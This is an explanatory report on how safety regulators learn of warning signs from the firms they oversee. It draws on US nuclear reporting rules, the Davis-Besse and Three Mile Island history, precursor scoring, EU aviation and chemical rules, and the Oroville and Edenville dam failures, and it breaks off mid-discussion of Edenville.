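# How safety regulators learn of warning signs from the firms they oversee

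## How does a safety regulator find out what is happening inside a firm?

A safety regulator is a public body that sets or enforces safety requirements for a firm and can demand information or action from it. Regulators oversee dams, nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical works, but the people who know most about the condition of the equipment do not work for the regulator. In March 2002, the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a pineapple-sized cavity in the steel head of its reactor vessel. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, had already seen signs of leakage and corrosion. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an audit by GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, found that the inspectors did not know what these signs meant.

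The owner is the firm or body legally responsible for a hazardous facility, and is called a licensee if it operates under a licence. Information asymmetry means that the owner knows more about the system's condition than the regulator does. A warning sign is an observation, available before an accident, that shows, if read correctly, that the risk is higher than people assumed. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as two aircraft passing too close. A precursor is an event or condition that forms part of the chain of failures needed for a serious accident. An emergency pump that no longer starts is a precursor even before anything else goes wrong, because one fewer failure is now needed for an accident.

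The distinction between events and conditions matters in drafting a reporting rule. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) compared reporting in nine US industries to find lessons for AI. They count near misses and harmful events as incidents, and treat hazards, meaning dangerous conditions inside the system, as separate and earlier. A rule that covers only incidents can therefore leave a regulator unaware of a hazard such as a broken pump.

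A firm learns about its hazards from its own tests, from customers' and workers' complaints, and from running the process every day. Regulators sometimes try to find out for themselves, but an outsider can seldom reproduce the firm's knowledge at a tolerable cost. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004), a law review article on how US agencies get information from industry, describes an attempt by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to establish whether cigarette makers added nicotine to their products. The FDA's laboratory tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times, almost round the clock, and learned nothing useful. The agency got much further with information from inside the industry.

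### The channels

The simplest method is to require event reports, in which an owner must tell the regulator about certain events defined by law within a set time. This works well for sudden, unmistakable events, like an injury or an emergency shutdown. It also reaches firms that would never volunteer bad news, which Coglianese and colleagues see as the main advantage of compulsory reporting. It works poorly for slow deterioration, because there is no single event to report. The owner also usually makes the first judgement about whether an event meets the legal test.

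Owners partly fill that gap by sending in test results, production figures or safety indicators at regular intervals, so the regulator can follow a trend or compare plants. The NRC, for instance, gave each plant colour-coded ratings based on its own inspection findings and on figures that owners reported for equipment failures, unplanned power changes and coolant leakage. Davis-Besse's ratings were all green, the best colour, until the cavity was discovered. Indicators cover only what somebody chose to measure, and GAO pointed out that neither the indicators nor the inspections directly assessed the plant's safety culture, meaning the priority its staff and managers gave to safety.

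A regulator that inspects a firm no longer has to take the owner's word. Inspectors can look at the equipment, read the maintenance log and question the person who wrote it, but they cannot look at everything. According to GAO, the operator of a US nuclear plant typically wrote several thousand reports a year on conditions that needed attention. The NRC concentrated on the equipment it considered most important for safety. That is a sensible way to use scarce inspectors, but it depends on what the regulator already believes about where the danger lies. If those beliefs are wrong, inspections will tend to miss the same dangers the regulator has overlooked.

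A resident inspector is a regulator's employee stationed permanently at a facility, who sees it on ordinary days as well as on days the owner has prepared for. The NRC keeps such inspectors at every operating plant. They notice odd recurring faults that a visiting team would miss, though they are rarely specialists in every system there. GAO found that staff did not routinely share with NRC managers and technical specialists information that they considered unimportant, so a specialist who might have recognised a warning sign could remain unaware of it.

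In a third-party review, engineers or auditors who work for neither the owner nor the regulator examine the facility. They can bring expertise that the regulator lacks, and they may look at matters that routine inspection leaves out. For example, when Davis-Besse restarted, the NRC required yearly independent assessments of its safety culture for five years. But the owner often pays the reviewers, supplies many of their documents and agrees the scope with them, and even a competent review will find nothing wrong if its scope leaves out the problem.

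Confidential voluntary reports come from people who saw or did something that no instrument recorded. The body that receives a report knows who made it but keeps the name from others; in an anonymous system, even that body doesn't know. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, including pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants and technicians. Such programmes are good at catching near misses and honest mistakes but poor at showing how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report. People also stop reporting if they expect a fine. For that reason, Wei and Heim observe, few systems manage both to help an industry learn about its failures and to punish those responsible.

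Reports from several groups can also give a fuller record of a single event. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system. Air traffic staff contributed 7 per cent of the total and added detail to another 7 per cent that others had reported.

Workers' complaints differ from voluntary safety reports because the worker is usually accusing somebody. They may be the only channel that can expose deliberate concealment by managers. Coglianese and colleagues note that employees who disclose damaging information can lose their jobs and struggle to find another in the same industry. NRC rules forbid employers to dismiss or demote people for reporting violations, or to make settlements that would stop them from talking to the agency. A regulator can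 also seek out informants, as FDA staff did when they tracked down former tobacco employees. But workers can only complain about dangers they have recognised.

Regulators can also formally demand documents, by subpoena or by a written request that the firm must answer. US courts have allowed agencies to make very broad demands, provided that Congress has given them the power. The FDA, for example, had no general subpoena power when it investigated tobacco. Demands are most useful when the regulator already suspects something and wants proof. They work poorly for finding unsuspected problems, because the regulator must know what to ask for and firms seldom volunteer more than they are asked for.

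Regulators also find it hard to tell whether a firm's answer is complete. Coglianese and colleagues give an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency, which requires companies to hand over their studies of toxic substances. When the agency waived penalties for late disclosure over a five-year period, companies produced 11,000 old studies that it had never received. Some companies said that the rules had been ambiguous and that they had hidden nothing, which may be true, but the agency had still lacked the studies.

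### Four points at which a warning sign can be lost

A sign has to survive several steps before it protects anyone. It can be lost at any of four points:

1. Nobody at the firm notices it. Davis-Besse staff cleaned boric acid from the plant's air coolers so often that the work became routine maintenance.
2. The firm does not pass it on. The drug company Eli Lilly left overseas deaths out of its US application to market the medicine Oraflex.
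3. The regulator does not understand it. A resident inspector at Davis-Besse said that photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the reactor would not have struck him as significant.
4. The regulator understands it and does not act. The NRC knew that Davis-Besse was at high risk of cracked tubing, drafted an order to shut it down, and then let it run until mid-February 2002.

To "notice" a warning sign here means to recognise what it indicates. The Davis-Besse staff saw the acid they were scrubbing off but did not realise that it pointed to a serious leak. One case can involve several of these failures, as Davis-Besse did, but they are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. Heavier penalties for concealment may change the behaviour of a firm that is hiding something, but they do nothing for a firm that has misread its own plant. Extra reports help a regulator that is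 short of information, but they may leave a regulator worse off if it cannot interpret the reports it already has.

### Why organisations miss what is in front of them

The best-known account of unnoticed warning signs is *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), which the British sociologist Barry Turner based on eleven years of British inquiries into accidents and disasters. He argued that disasters incubate. An organisation starts with beliefs about its hazards and with precautions that everyone considers adequate. Events that contradict those beliefs then accumulate, often for years, until a trigger exposes them and the rescue work begins.

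The journal article *Barry Turner* quotes Turner as limiting the incubation period to chains of events that are "discrepant, but are not perceived or are misperceived". If the only fault was a bad response to a warning that somebody had recognised, he would more likely have called the result an accident. In a disaster, so many faults have built up that the final error hardly matters. Choo (2008) develops Turner's idea in *Organizational Disasters* and names denial and structural impediments among the reasons why organisations filter out warnings or fail to see them as warnings.

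This is difficult for a regulator because the most useful evidence comes from a long quiet period in which there may be no event to report. The evidence for the theory is also limited. An inquiry starts from a known disaster and works backwards, so the signs it finds look clearer than they did at the time. It also cannot establish how often the same signs appeared at facilities where nothing went wrong.

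The sociologist Diane Vaughan was more concerned with signs that some people in an organisation do see. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examined how NASA decided to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. She used the term "structural secrecy" for what *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes as a lack of communication within the layers of NASA's administration. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary for people who work on patient safety, describes the problem as knowledge dispersed among silos, made worse by a tendency towards secrecy within each one. If engineers in one office hold one piece of the evidence and a contractor holds another, the summary that goes to senior managers may contain neither, even if nobody has ordered a cover-up.

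Structural secrecy worked alongside what Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance, in which people at NASA gradually redefined anomalies as normal, including the cold-weather behaviour of the O-rings that sealed the booster rockets. Vaughan (2004) also recounts that contractor engineers openly objected on the eve of the Challenger launch because of the forecast cold, but NASA managers went ahead. The investigating commission later found that managers had suppressed information about the dispute.

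How often is a firm's silence deliberate? In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan accepted that many violations may fit the picture of the firm as an "amoral calculator" that breaks rules when it gains from doing so. But she objected that researchers had collected little evidence on how firms make these decisions, so strategies for controlling firms rested on untested assumptions.

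### Getting a firm to talk

Coglianese and colleagues consider firms that do know and that calculate whether telling the regulator is in their interest. They start from the premise that an industry's silence depends on every firm in it, because once one firm has told the regulator about a hazard, or about a cheap way to reduce it, the regulator can use the information against all of them. They illustrate this with two firms, A and B, and invented payoffs in which a higher number is better for the firm.

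| What the firms do | Payoffs to A and B when their interests match | Payoffs to A and B when B can gain by talking |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| A stays silent, B talks | 0, 8 | 0, 11 |
| A talks, B stays silent | 8, 0 | 8, 0 |
| Both talk | 6, 6 | 4, 6 |

When the firms' interests match, each does best by staying silent, as long as it trusts the other to do the same. If A expects B to talk, A should talk too, because it gets 6 instead of 0. In the right-hand column, B's incentives are different. By talking, B gets 11 instead of 10 if A is silent, and 6 instead of 0 if A talks, so B will talk whatever A does. A can work this out, so it talks too, to get 4 instead of 0. Doubt about the other firm's payoffs may be enough to make a firm talk.

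A regulator can look for the firm with the least to lose from disclosure, or reward disclosure so that a firm has less to lose. In the 1970s, aerosol makers opposed a ban on propellants that damage the ozone layer. But S.C. Johnson Wax used them in only a small fraction of its aerosols and had developed a water-based alternative. It announced that it would stop using the propellants, which showed officials that a ban was feasible.

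The article argues that both approaches work best in private, because other firms punish those who talk. One former executive described trade association leaders and competitors who remembered his company's cooperation and withheld their support on later issues. The article therefore favours telephone calls and private meetings over public hearings, and calls for administrative law to leave some room for confidentiality. The obvious objection is that private dealings between officials and industry lead regulators to serve the firms they oversee. The article accepts that risk as one to weigh against the information gained.

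The argument about how agencies get the information they need to write rules for a whole industry applies only partly to the condition of one dam or reactor. A rival owner may know what a safer design costs, but is unlikely to know that a particular spillway has cracked. For problems like this, the useful differences of interest are inside the firm, between the managers who would bear the cost of a repair and the engineers, contractors and workers who have seen the crack.

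## What must an owner report, and how quickly?

If an engineer tells a dam's owner about a crack in the spillway, the legal definition of the owner's duty to report largely determines whether the regulator hears about it too.

The reporting threshold determines what an owner must report. It can be based on harm (such as a death), an event (such as an emergency shutdown) or a condition (such as a broken pump). Near misses count only if the threshold covers what "could have" happened, which requires engineering judgement.

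The reporting clock is the time an owner has to report and the moment that time starts. Starting the clock when the event occurs is strict, but an owner can't report what it hasn't noticed. Starting it at discovery is fairer, but gives more time to an owner that is slow to notice problems or doesn't look for them. The deadline then depends on what counts as discovery, which could be the day a technician sees a strange reading or the day a manager agrees that the reading is significant.

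Speed also conflicts with completeness. An hour after a pump fails, the owner may know only that it failed, but the regulator needs to know the cause to warn other plants. Rules commonly require a short first notice, follow-up, and then a fuller report, along with a general duty to be accurate. It also matters who receives the report, because an emergency centre can send help, but an office that compares reports from many plants is more likely to spot a pattern.

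### The US nuclear rules

The rules for US nuclear plants cover each of these elements in unusual detail. The licensee must first call the NRC's Operations Center within a time that depends on the event. This requirement is in section 50.72 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.72), which the government publishes online in the eCFR as *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*.

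| Deadline | What the licensee must report by telephone |
|---|---|
| Straight after telling state or local agencies, and within 1 hour | The declaration of an emergency under the plant's emergency plan |
| 1 hour | A departure from the plant's technical specifications (the operating limits in its licence) that the rules permit in an emergency |
| 4 hours | The start of a shutdown that the technical specifications require; emergency cooling water entering the reactor system; an unplanned trip of a running reactor; a safety or environmental event on which the licensee plans a news release or informs another agency |
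| 8 hours | A seriously degraded plant; an unanalysed condition that significantly degrades safety; an unplanned start of certain safety systems; a condition that could have prevented a safety function; the transport of a contaminated person to hospital; a major loss of emergency communications |

The news-release test, which has little to do with danger, serves a second purpose that the NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) describes as responding to "heightened public concern".

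The eight-hour list includes near misses. A licensee must call about any condition that, when it was discovered, could have prevented the plant from shutting down safely, removing heat, containing radioactive material or limiting an accident. For example, if a test shows that both emergency pumps have faulty wiring, the licensee must report it even though nothing has happened. The failure of a single component is exempt if backup equipment in the same system was working and available, so a precursor such as a broken emergency pump may not have to be reported under this rule if a second pump was ready to run.

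Because of that exception, owners don't have to phone the NRC about thousands of routine faults. It also means that the NRC may not get a call until the last layer of protection is lost.

The one-, four- and eight-hour deadlines run from when the event occurs. But the same section also covers events discovered up to three years after they occur, and an event discovered two years later can't be reported within eight hours of occurring. The text makes sense only if reports of old events fall due when the licensee discovers them, and it would be clearer if it stated this.

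After the first call, the licensee must immediately report any worsening of the plant's condition, the results of its assessments and how well its response is working. It must also report "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". This requirement is valuable because a licensee might otherwise wait to report such behavior until it had an explanation. The NRC can ask the licensee to keep a line open throughout the event.

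After the telephone call, 10 CFR 50.73 (eCFR, *Licensee event report system*) gives the licensee 60 days from discovery of the event to submit a written licensee event report. According to the NRC's training material, the reporting system is meant to help with emergency response and to feed operating experience back into plant operations. The call mainly serves the first purpose, while the written report helps other plants learn from the event.

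The report must contain a narrative that a knowledgeable reader can follow without knowing the plant. The licensee has to give the state of the plant before the event, the times of what happened, the cause of each failure if known, how the failure was discovered, and the make and model of each component that failed. The report must also assess what other equipment could have done the same job, list earlier similar events at the plant, and name a person who can answer questions. The NRC can demand more information in writing if the event is unusually complex or significant.

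The written duty covers older conditions than the telephone duty does. If a dangerous condition ended before anyone discovered it, the licensee does not have to call under the "could have prevented" test, but may still have to file a written report if the condition existed within the previous three years. With some exceptions, a licensee must also report in writing that it operated the plant in a way its technical specifications prohibited. The single broken pump may therefore have to be reported after all, if it was out of service for longer than the specifications allowed.

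Section 50.73 has specific provisions for failures that share a cause. Nuclear plants rely on duplicate equipment, called trains, so that one failure does not disable a safety function. If a single cause, such as a bad batch of lubricant, disables two trains of the same safety system, or one train in each of several systems, the licensee must report it. But one of the provisions on shared causes, which covers trains in different systems, exempts "normal and expected wear or degradation". A licensee that has come to regard a fault as normal will naturally apply this exemption to it.

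A supplier may find a problem before the licensee does. For example, a valve manufacturer may discover that it has sold the same faulty part to a dozen plants. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements* lists the duty to report defects and noncompliance under Part 21 of Title 10, which applies to suppliers as well as owners. Part 21 covers defects that could create a substantial safety hazard, meaning a major reduction in the protection of the public.

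Under Part 21, a company has 60 days from discovering a suspected defect to evaluate it, or to send an interim report if it can't finish in time. It then has five working days to inform a director or responsible officer, who has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to do so in writing. A company can therefore take more than two months to notify the NRC of a real defect. A supplier that can't evaluate the problem must pass it to its customers within five working days of realising this. Part 21 defines discovery as the completion of the document that first identifies the problem, so an engineer's worry that nobody has written down may not start the 60 days.

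Under 10 CFR 50.9, the information a licensee gives the NRC, and the records the rules require it to keep, must be complete and accurate in all material respects. The licensee must also tell the NRC within two working days if it identifies information with significant implications for public health and safety that no other rule requires it to report. It breaks this second requirement only if it had itself identified the information as significant, so a firm that has not understood its own evidence is not in breach.

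### Has the rewriting of the NRC's rules changed this?

The NRC has not yet changed its requirements for telephone and written reports, but a proposal to do so is under way. On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* gives deadlines of nine months for proposed rules and 18 months, or late November 2026, for final ones. As of July 2026, the official text showed that section 50.72 was last amended in 2023 and section 50.73 in 2007.

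The relevant proposal, "Regulatory Enhancements for Reactor Licensing, Decommissioning, and Operational Oversight", affects both Part 21 and Part 50. In February 2026, the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) scheduled the final version for 23 November. By 1 September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed the date as 31 March 2027, about four months after the deadline in Executive Order 14300.

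*Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 11 September 2026) reports that the NRC wants to update the reporting of non-emergency events, clarify the reporting of defects, and reduce routine reporting and record-keeping. The public has 30 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register. Until then, the rewrite had mostly dealt with other subjects. The NRC later completed a rule that lets applicants reuse data from government demonstration reactors, and called it the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

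New types of plant may come under a separate framework called Part 53, which the NRC published in final form in March 2026. Owners with a Part 53 licence still have a duty to call, and eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants* contains the equivalent section for their plants.

Pressure to cut the reports began long before the order. In 2000 the NRC reduced or removed reporting of events of little or no safety significance and doubled the time for a written report from 30 days to 60. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned to abolish the non-emergency telephone reports. Nuclear News' *NRC to consider eliminating nonemergency notification requirements* (2021) reported that the agency had agreed to consider the issues in its rulemaking.

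Two private citizens who commented on the petition suggested that the NRC keep only the telephone reports that had no written counterpart under section 50.73. The case for removing this duplication is reasonable. Control room staff have more important work during an event than compiling a notice that duplicates a later report, and a resident inspector may already know what has happened.

But the events that require both a phone call and a written report tend to be the most dangerous ones. Under the citizens' suggestion, the NRC would still get calls about news releases and contaminated patients, because no written report covers them. It would lose the eight-hour call about a seriously degraded plant, because the licensee also has to describe that in writing. Unless the licensee had declared an emergency, its formal deadline for telling the NRC would go from eight hours to 60 days. The call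 and the written report contain much of the same information, but the NRC can intervene in an event it hears about the same day.

### The valve that stuck twice

A near miss at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where the owner found the cavity in 2002, did much to shape the system. On 24 September 1977, a fault in the water supply to the plant's steam generators raised the pressure in the reactor system. A relief valve opened to let out steam, as it should, but then stuck open, so the reactor began to lose cooling water.

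The operators judged how much water the reactor had by the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure in the system, and that level misled them. The valve sat on top of this tank. With the valve open, pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system turned to steam, and the steam pushed water up into the tank, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had learned to avoid filling the tank completely, and they turned off the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water.

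After about 20 minutes they realised that the valve was open, and they closed a second valve behind it. The plant was running at only 9 per cent of full power, so the fuel was producing little heat and suffered no damage.

Joseph Kelly, an engineer at the reactor's designer, Babcock & Wilcox, proposed in November 1977 that the company tell its customers when operators could safely turn off the emergency pumps. Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, argued for this more forcefully in February 1978. He warned that if the reactor had been at full power, the same sequence of events would quite possibly have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel.

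The department that dealt with customers worried that Dunn's instructions might cause a different problem by filling the whole system with water. In August 1978 it asked another manager to settle the question. Nobody had done so by 28 March 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open on a Babcock & Wilcox reactor running near full power at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators again saw a high water level in the pressuriser and cut back the emergency pumps. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

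A duty to report the 1977 event would not have been enough to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, because the NRC already knew about the event. *The Need for Change* (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979) found that the company and the NRC had both investigated it, but that neither had told other plants what their operators should do. In January 1978, an NRC official had pointed out that operators might make the mistake they later made at Three Mile Island. The NRC had nobody whose job was to read reports from one plant and work out what they meant for the others.

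Later in 1979, the NRC created an Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data to do that work. Its first director was Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority who had independently warned that the water level in the pressuriser could mislead operators. The industry founded its own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, to evaluate plants and circulate lessons among them. In 1980 the NRC issued a rule requiring plants to report significant events immediately, and a dedicated telephone line connected each plant to a duty officer available 24 hours a day. The present system of written reports dates from 1983 and replaced requirements that differed from plant to plant.

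### How close was it?

Analysts who receive thousands of reports need a way to tell minor problems from near-accidents. Since 1979, the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme has estimated how close each event came to damaging a reactor core. The idea came from a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis, which urged the NRC in 1978 to make more use of operating experience when estimating risk.

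The programme's basic measure is the conditional core damage probability, the probability of core damage given that the event occurred. Analysts treat the failures that happened as certain, then use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor loses its normal supply of cooling water and that one of its two backup systems doesn't work. The other backup fails with probability 0.01. If it does fail, the operators still have time to restore cooling by hand, and they fail to do so with probability 0.1. The score is:

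1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

The 1 stands for what has already happened. This event had a one in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage, even if the second backup in fact started without trouble.

The NRC's published threshold is one in a million for a precursor and one in 1,000 for a significant precursor. The invented event is therefore exactly at the threshold for a significant precursor, and 1,000 times the minimum for a precursor. When analysts later applied the method to the 1977 event at Davis-Besse, it scored far above the threshold for a significant precursor.

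If a pump was broken but never needed, no event started the sequence, so analysts instead estimate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. Suppose the first backup in the example was broken for a tenth of a year, and the plant loses its normal cooling once every ten years on average. The chance of losing normal cooling during that period was about 0.01. Multiplying by 0.001 gives a 0.00001 chance of core damage. If the first backup had been working, with its own failure probability of 0.01, the chance would have been 0.0000001. The increase is almost exactly one in 100,000, which makes the broken backup a precursor, though not a significant one.

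These calculations depend on accurate probabilities. The 0.1 in the example has to be the operators' chance of failure after the second backup has failed, when alarms are sounding and instruments may be giving false readings. If confused operators would fail half the time, the score rises to 0.005. Worse, operators may turn off the working safety system themselves, as the 1977 event shows. An analyst who treats equipment failures and operator errors as independent will then badly underestimate the risk.

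The method solves much of the problem of volume. The programme's first large study, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), started with about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors, few enough for a regulator to examine seriously. However, the programme cannot score a hazard that nobody has found or reported, and its models include only the routes to an accident that somebody has thought of.

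### Dams, aircraft and chemical sites

The reporting threshold is very different in other industries. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates most hydropower dams that the federal government doesn't own, and 18 CFR 12.10 sets out what their owners must report. In the European Union, Regulation 376/2014 covers safety occurrences in civil aviation, and the Seveso III Directive of 2012 covers sites that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals.

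| | US hydropower dams (18 CFR 12.10) | EU aviation (Regulation 376/2014) | EU chemical sites (Seveso III) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Any condition that might compromise the safety of the dam or its associated works; deaths and serious injuries | Listed types of occurrence that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety | A major accident, such as a large fire, explosion or release that causes serious danger |
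| Who reports to whom | The owner to FERC's regional engineer | Pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance staff and others, usually to their employer, which reports to the authority | The site operator to the national authority |
| Clock | As soon as practicable after discovery, preferably within 72 hours | 72 hours from awareness for the individual, then 72 hours for the employer | As soon as practicable after the accident |
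| Follow-up | A written report by a date that the regional engineer sets | If there is a safety risk, first results of the analysis within 30 days and final results normally within three months | Causes, substances, effects and countermeasures, with updates if new facts emerge |
| Near misses | Included if they reveal a dangerous condition | Included | Outside the operator's duty to notify |

The duty to report starts latest for chemical sites, because only an accident triggers it. If a site's last safety valve prevents an explosion, the directive doesn't require the operator to notify anyone. The operator must have internal procedures for reporting and investigating near misses, so an inspector can ask for the record later. National governments must inform the European Commission of accidents above certain levels of harm, and the directive encourages them to include near misses of particular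 technical interest. Their own laws can require more reporting, but under the directive alone, the authority has to discover most near misses through inspection. The directive doesn't cover sites with quantities of chemicals below its thresholds, or most transport of chemicals outside the sites.

Under European aviation law, the duty to report can arise before any harm occurs. An occurrence includes any safety-related event that could endanger an aircraft or a person if not corrected, so two aircraft that pass too close can trigger a report even if both land safely. Individuals as well as companies must report, which makes it harder for a manager to hide an event, and the law protects those who report from some penalties. Companies and authorities must also analyse the reports, which go into a shared European database where patterns across airlines and countries can emerge.

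The compulsory duty to report still leaves gaps because it applies only to listed roles and types of occurrence. Cabin crew, for example, will usually report through the voluntary system unless they have to stand in for the pilots. The required analysis of reports can reveal a gradual decline in the quality of an airline's maintenance, but only if the decline shows up in the reports.

The dam rule has the broadest threshold of the three. Its wording is "might compromise", and the accompanying definition lists examples such as unusual instrument readings, new cracks and changes in seepage. No accident or near miss has to happen first. In principle, a regulator of slowly deteriorating structures needs a threshold this broad. The nuclear telephone rule is narrower, since it does not require a report of a single failure if a backup is available.

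The rule is less strict about timing, since the 72 hours are only a preference. It doesn't cover most US dams, which produce no electricity and are regulated by states or not at all. It also doesn't require owners to tell each other about a shared design fault, which leaves that task to FERC. Its largest gap is that the reporting period starts when the owner discovers a condition that affects safety, so an owner that has looked at the same crack for 20 years and considers it harmless will see nothing to report.

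## Why did dam regulators miss the danger at Oroville and Edenville?

The main spillway at Oroville Dam in California, the channel that carries surplus water past the dam, developed cracks in its concrete almost as soon as the builders had finished it. The owner, the California Department of Water Resources (DWR), kept repairing the cracks for nearly 50 years, until the spillway broke apart in February 2017. Edenville Dam in Michigan collapsed during a flood on 19 May 2020. Inspectors and consultants had examined both dams many times, and the records already contained evidence of each dam's weakness.

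### How a regulator learns about a dam

FERC regulates the dams it licenses to generate hydropower, while state authorities regulate more than 90 per cent of US dams. Oroville and Edenville both generated electricity, so FERC regulated both, although Michigan took over regulation of Edenville in September 2018. Apart from the reports owners must make, FERC had four main ways to find out about a dam's condition.

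The regulator's first way of finding problems was to send its own engineers. They inspected Edenville at least once a year after it got its licence in 1998, checking for cracks, slumps, sinkholes and wet ground, but they could not see how tightly the soil inside the dam was packed.

Instruments gave some information about the inside of the dam. Piezometers measure water pressure in the soil, small weirs measure how much water seeps out, and survey markers show whether the crest is sinking. By 2015 Edenville had 18 piezometers in three of its four embankments, but none in the fourth, which later failed.

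Every five years the owner also had to hire an independent consultant for a safety review under Part 12D of FERC's regulations. The consultant read the design and construction documents, inspected the dam, and reviewed the instrument readings, earlier calculations and operating practice. France, Alvi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Investigation of Failures of Edenville and Sanford Dams* that a consultant who recommends expensive work may lose the client. The reviewer could also be connected to the work under review, as at Edenville, where the firm that wrote the 2010 review had done stability and flood studies for the owner in the preceding years.

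From the mid-2000s the five-year review included a potential failure mode analysis. A small group, usually with members from FERC, the owner and the consultant, lists the ways the dam could fail and puts each into one of four categories. Category I is for the most significant failure modes, Category II for lesser ones, Category III for those the group needs more information about, and Category IV for those it has ruled out. France and colleagues argue that a failure mode should rarely go into Category IV, because later groups tend not to look at it again.

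### Oroville: the rock in the geology reports

Oroville is the tallest dam in the United States. On 7 February 2017, water running down its main spillway got through cracks and joints in the concrete, pushed up on the slab from below and tore a section loose. The water then quickly eroded the weak rock underneath and undermined more of the slab.

DWR closed the gates to look at the damage. Reopening them would destroy more of the spillway, but keeping them shut would let the lake rise until it ran over the emergency spillway, which had never been used. Debris had also raised the river below the dam and was threatening to flood the powerhouse. Managers limited the flow to protect the powerhouse, against the advice of engineers and geologists who had by then realised how poor the rock was. The lake went over the emergency spillway and rapidly eroded the ground below it, and the authorities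 ordered an evacuation. Water News Network's *Final Verdict on Oroville Dam* reports that 188,000 people had to leave.

Geologists had documented the poor rock at Oroville's two spillways. The Independent Forensic Team (2018), a group of outside engineers who investigated the incident, found that the designers had not properly dealt with it and that every later review wrongly described the foundation as good-quality rock. The California Department of Water Resources, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and outside consultants all had opportunities to correct this error. None did, although California had one of the country's leading dam safety programmes.

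The cracks ran above and along the drainage pipes under the slab, and the drains carried a surprising amount of water. Engineers at first thought this was unusual but soon decided it was "normal" and needed only regular repairs. Vaughan described the same change in judgment at NASA. The repairs did not last and may have made matters worse, though a fresh patch can look like good maintenance to an inspector. Meanwhile, the steel inside the concrete corroded.

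Anyone who compared the geology reports with the drawings and repair history might have seen that Oroville's spillway was a thin, cracked slab on rock that would wash away. According to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, the investigators' interim memo reported no sign that anyone had reviewed the spillway's original design since construction. More frequent inspections would probably not have helped, because inspectors would have seen the same concrete and read the same description of the rock.

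The Independent Forensic Team criticised the California Department of Water Resources (DWR), which owns Oroville Dam, for relying too heavily on its regulators, and mentioned bureaucratic limits on the specialist staff DWR could hire. An owner that treats a passed inspection as proof of safety stops looking for problems itself, even though the regulator is relying on the owner to know its own dam.

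### Edenville: loose sand in a dry slope

Edenville was an earth dam, built in the 1920s across the Tittabawassee and Tobacco rivers to form Wixom Lake. Its embankments were about 6,000 feet long. The last private owner, Boyce Hydro, also owned the Secord and Smallwood dams upstream and the Sanford Dam downstream.

At 5.35 p.m. on 19 May 2020, with the lake about three feet above its previous record, part of the eastern embankment slid away in less than ten seconds. The water then destroyed Sanford Dam. The flooding wrecked more than 100 homes (White, *Michigan is off the hook in lawsuit over 2020 dam collapse*, 2026), and about 11,000 people had to evacuate (Michigan Public, *Former Edenville Dam owner liable for $120 million in environmental damages*, 2023). Nobody is known to have died. The county's emergency manager, uneasy about what the dam's operator was telling her, had started the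 evacuation the night before, although on one reading of the official emergency plan she should have waited until the dam failed.

The cause was static liquefaction. Grains in wet sand normally carry weight by pressing against each other. If the sand is loose and something disturbs it, the grains start to pack more tightly and squeeze the water between them. If the water can't escape fast enough, it carries the load instead of the grains, and the sand flows like a liquid. Most engineers who worked on water dams considered this a danger only in earthquakes. Specialists in mine-waste dams had begun to take it more seriously after several collapses, such as the one at Brumadinho in Brazil in 2019.

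The 1924 specification for Edenville called for soil in compacted layers, but the builders apparently tipped much of it into place and left it loose. Engineers later found evidence of this in boreholes. In a standard test, a crew counts how many hammer blows it takes to drive a sampling tube one foot into the ground, and fewer than about 10 blows generally indicates loose sand. Borings in the embankment gave counts of 5 to 14 in 1987 and 4 to 15 in 2003. In 2010, a crew drilled very near the spot that later failed and got counts of 2 to 10.

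Engineers judge whether a slope will hold by calculating its factor of safety, the strength of the soil along a possible slip surface divided by the stress pushing the soil down the slope. At 1.0 the slope is about to slide, and FERC required at least 1.5 for normal lake levels. Before the collapse, consultants had calculated the factor for only two cross-sections of the dam.

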